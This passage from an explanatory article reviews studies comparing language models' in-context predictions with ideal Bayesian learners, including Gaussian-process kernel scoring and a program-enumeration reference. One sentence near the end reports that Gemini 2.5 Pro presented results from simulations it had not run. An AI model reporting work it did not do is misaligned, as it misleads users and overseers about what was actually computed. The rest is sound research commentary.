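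Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters sometimes beat nearest neighbour. The Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse than the smaller. With the stated variances, any model that does worse than nearest neighbour would also do worse than always answering zero.

### Measuring a bias towards rough functions

To find out what kind of functions the models expect, Akata and colleagues adapted a method from research on human learning. They gave the same exemplars to Gaussian processes with different kernels. Each one forecasts the next output as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and the language model's prediction ŷ receives the score

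log p(ŷ) = −½ [ log(2πv) + (ŷ − μ)²/v ]

The kernel with the highest average score is the estimate of the model's bias. With one feature, the rough kernel mentioned earlier scored highest, even when the hidden functions were smooth.

The artefact that Akata and colleagues warn of arises because rough kernels give wider forecasts, so a prediction far from the mean lowers their score less. In the invented example below, the prediction is closer to the smooth kernel's mean, but the rough kernel scores higher.

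| | Smooth kernel | Rough kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the prediction to the mean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation of the forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Score after adding 0.25 to both variances | −0.42 | −0.61 |

The last row illustrates the researchers' correction, which adds the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every forecast. With this correction, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the Qwen3 models' predictions better, so the evidence is stronger for the bias towards short length scales than for a bias towards jagged functions.

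Smoother kernels scored best before correction as the number of features grew, and the smoothest kernel scored best with three or four. Akata and colleagues suggest that the models are biased towards more regular functions in higher dimensions, but the width of the forecasts could also explain this. The scoring assumed that outputs have a variance of 1, a thousand times the stated value. With four features, most predictions would then lie near the centre of a very wide forecast. Narrower forecasts score higher there, and smooth kernels give the narrowest ones. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged −0.74 under the smoothest kernel and −0.88 under the roughest. A prediction at the centre of a forecast with a variance of 1 would score −0.92, so these scores probably reflect little besides the widths.

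The researchers then tried to change the bias by training a small set of additional weights on smooth functions of one feature. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the correct outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generated several answers and was rewarded for those with smaller errors. Both methods brought errors on new functions closer to those of the Gaussian process. The table gives the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions after 2,000 training steps, measured under the smooth kernel it trained on. Scores this low mean that some predictions were far outside the kernel's narrow forecasts.

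| Test functions | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Akata and colleagues think the second row shows that supervised fine-tuning overfitted the model to smooth functions, while with reinforcement learning it learned something more general. The row is ambiguous by itself, because a model that predicts rough functions well should score badly under a smooth kernel. Part of the improvement elsewhere may also come from fewer stray predictions, which is how the researchers explain similar results for a Llama model.

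### Every short program on a tiny machine

Gaussian processes cover numerical functions, but many hidden rules are more like small computer programs. Ozelim and Zenil (2026) calculated the ideal predictions for rules of this kind in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. Each rule is a program for a machine that works on a tape of bits. The machine has five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, start a loop, and end a loop. A loop repeats while the current bit is 1. A program starts on the first bit of its input, with zeros on the rest of the tape. Its output is the stretch of tape it visited.

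The researchers ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Each program p has the weight w(p) = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. An extra instruction usually adds two or three bits, so short programs count for much more than long ones. Given exemplars E, the ideal probability of output s for the query q is

P(s | q, E) = Σ w(p) over programs that fit E and turn q into s / Σ w(p) over programs that fit E

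A small case can be checked by hand. It allows only programs of up to three instructions and has one exemplar, in which the input 0 gives the output 00. The query is the input 1. Fourteen programs fit the exemplar. A two-instruction program has 8 times the weight of a three-instruction program, and a one-instruction program has 32 times that weight.

| Programs that fit the exemplar | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
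| --- | --- | --- |
| "Move left" and five longer programs with the same effect | 32 + 8 + 4 = 44 | 01 |
| "Move right" and five longer programs with the same effect | 32 + 8 + 4 = 44 | 10 |
| Two programs that loop forever on this input | 2 | None |

The ideal learner gives 01 a probability of 44/90, or 49%, and gives 10 the same. If a second exemplar shows that 11 becomes 01, only the first group still fits, and the probability of 01 rises to 100%. (The full reference also gives half its weight to a mirrored machine on which 0 and 1 swap roles, which removes a preference for zeros.)

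Ozelim and Zenil used two tasks. In the induction task, models predict a program's output for a new input after seeing zero to eight examples. In the continuation task, models receive an input and the first part of the output, and predict whether the next symbol is 0, 1 or the end. The study covered 105 model configurations, but the probabilities behind the answers were available for only 46 distinct models. The developers of several leading models don't provide them. Models ran with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

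With eight exemplars, three configurations tied for the best result, answering 92% of induction queries correctly: GPT-4o from May 2024, Grok 4.5, and Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for refused queries. The average across all configurations was 62%. The ideal learner needed at most five exemplars to answer every query correctly, though the researchers had selected tasks that it could solve.

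For 45 of the 46 models, however, the probabilities were further from the ideal learner's than those of a random-keystroke predictor, which gives 0, 1 and the end a probability of one third each at every step. The researchers measured this distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

### Why accurate models can be far from the ideal

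Accuracy depends only on a model's chosen answer, while the divergence depends on all its probabilities. Suppose that, in the small case above, a model gives 01 a probability of 95% and 10 a probability of 5%. If the hidden program moves left, its answer of 01 is correct. The ideal learner gives each output 50% once programs that never stop are excluded, as they are in the benchmark, so the model's divergence from it is 0.21. Random keystrokes produce 01 and 10 equally often, because the strings are equally long, so a random predictor has zero divergence without having learned anything.

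The two results also come mostly from different situations. The 92% is for queries with eight exemplars, when the ideal learner has usually settled on one answer. In 93% of these cases, the benchmark compares probabilities over that single answer, so every predictor's divergence is zero. The distance score covers all numbers of exemplars, and half of it comes from the continuation task. Across models, accuracy was not clearly related to closeness to the ideal. For example, GPT-5.6 answered 86% of queries correctly but scored 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible predictor, 0.5 is random keystrokes and 1 is the ideal.

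Ozelim and Zenil attribute 89% of the divergence in the continuation task to predictions of when an output ends, which the reference itself predicts badly. They selected only outputs with three to eight bits, but the reference gives an average probability of 82% that an output ends after two bits. A model that correctly expects more bits therefore gets a worse score. The models also made their own mistakes, such as giving a median probability of 44% that an output ends before its first bit, which is impossible. Changing the prompt to mark the end with an "x" instead of a full stop changed the divergence by up to 0.24 in four of five models.

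When the researchers left out the end symbol and compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, 69 of 80 configurations were still further from the reference than random keystrokes were, though the average difference was about a third as large. The main result therefore still holds, but the ranking of models changes almost completely. This weakens two other findings of the study, that larger models are no closer to the ideal and that instruction training moves models away from it.

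Because the tasks were selected, the reference is also no longer the best predictor for them. Its average loss was 2.65 bits per symbol in the continuation task, compared with 1.59 for random keystrokes. Nearly half the configurations predicted the actual symbols better than the reference did, so being far from the "ideal" in this study doesn't necessarily mean predicting badly.

Among configurations that Ozelim and Zenil accessed through companies' online services, 41% of wrong answers in the induction task were exact copies of an output in the prompt, rising to 70% with eight exemplars. As the models received more exemplars, they also lost about one correct answer for every two they gained. The ideal learner lost one for every nine and always recovered, whereas the models ended with a wrong answer on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point. These losses don't prove that the models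 update badly, because an ideal learner can also lose a correct answer when a new exemplar rules out some of the programs that supported it. Together with the copying, though, they suggest that many answers depend on surface features of the prompt.

### The models never learned the distribution

The main objection to such comparisons is that the prompts don't specify the distribution the tasks are drawn from. Ozelim and Zenil's prompts mention a fixed program, but not the machine, the weights, the length limit or how the tasks were selected, and Akata and colleagues' prompts don't mention Gaussian processes. A model's predictions can therefore be far from the ideal learner's because the model updates badly or because it starts from a different prior (the probabilities it gives to the possible functions before any examples).

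Coin flips show how large the effect of the prior can be. Suppose two learners both update perfectly. One starts as if it had already seen one head and one tail, and the other as if it had seen seven heads and three tails. After n flips with h heads, their estimates of the probability of heads are

(1 + h)/(2 + n) and (7 + h)/(10 + n)

After 10 flips with 2 heads, the first learner estimates the chance of heads at 25% and the second at 45%. After 100 flips with 20 heads, their estimates are 21% and 25%. The prior's influence fades with more data, but the prior keeps much of its influence in tests with only a few examples.

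Ozelim and Zenil accept the objection, writing that a gap from their reference can't count as irrationality, because it reflects both how a model updates and what it assumes by default about programs. They defend the narrower claim that the models' probabilities look more like those of a machine without loops, or of simple symbol counts, than like those of their own machine. As evidence, they report that predictors based on symbol counts score about as far from the reference as the models do. But two predictors can be equally far from a reference and still differ greatly from each other, so the similar scores don't show that the models predict the way symbol counts do.

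Their second reply is a bound that holds for any prior. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives the true program a prior weight of w. That program produces its output with certainty, so the learner's probability for the whole output σ₁σ₂…σ_T can't be lower than w. This limits the learner's total loss:

Σₜ −log₂ Q(σₜ | σ₁ … σₜ₋₁) ≤ log₂(1/w)

A learner that gives the true program a weight of 1/1,000 can lose at most about 10 bits, however long the output is. In the continuation task, the models' losses exceeded 10 bits on 86.7% of outputs and 20 bits on 39.3%.

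These losses would count against Bayesian learning only if they kept growing, but every output in the test ends within nine symbols. The thresholds are also low. At 2.65 bits per symbol and 6.5 symbols per output, the reference loses about 17 bits on an average output, and the models lost about 5 bits more. A Bayesian learner would lose that much more if its prior gave the true output 1/32 of the reference's probability, which is entirely possible for a learner that has no prior information about this machine. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that their data can't exclude such a prior.

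They also recalculated the reference for the induction task with different program lengths and weights, which hardly changed the results. But both versions used the same machine, and what counts as a program for a model might differ much more than these two versions do.

The most direct control would be to describe the machine, the weights and the selection of tasks in the prompt. Ozelim and Zenil have not run this control, but two other studies suggest what to expect. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on coin flips. All the models started with a bias towards heads. Stating the coin's true bias in the prompt had little effect on the models without instruction training, but they adjusted when the prompt listed flips. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the models' priors rather than to faulty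 updating. If this holds for programs, much of the gap could come from the prior, and describing the distribution in words might not remove it.

In the second study, *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight classes of protein and gave models the exact probability of each class and of every experimental result. Even with this information, and without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal learner did. The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact answer when they used it. These updates are much harder than counting coin flips, which may explain why the two studies disagree about how well models update. Ozelim and Zenil's models also had little or no room to reason, so some of their gap from the ideal learner would probably remain even if they were given full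 information.

Full disclosure would also let a model calculate the answer explicitly, so a good score might not come from learning in its activations. When Filbry and colleagues made the probabilities too complicated for exact formulas, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results from simulations it had not run. It came close to the ideal only when it could run code. A model would also need code to compute a sum over 86 million programs.

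Fine-tuning can teach a model a distribution without describing it. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned models on smooth functions, the models' errors moved closer to the ideal learner's, as one would expect if part of the gap came from the models' prior. But the training may also have improved how the models process numbers, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate this effect from a change in the prior.

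Much longer prompts can also reduce the influence of the prior. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave pretrained models long sequences from hidden Markov models. The distance between the models' predictions and the true probabilities fell rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, then levelled off. Ozelim and Zenil's longest outputs are eight bits long, so their test may end long before a language model has finished learning.
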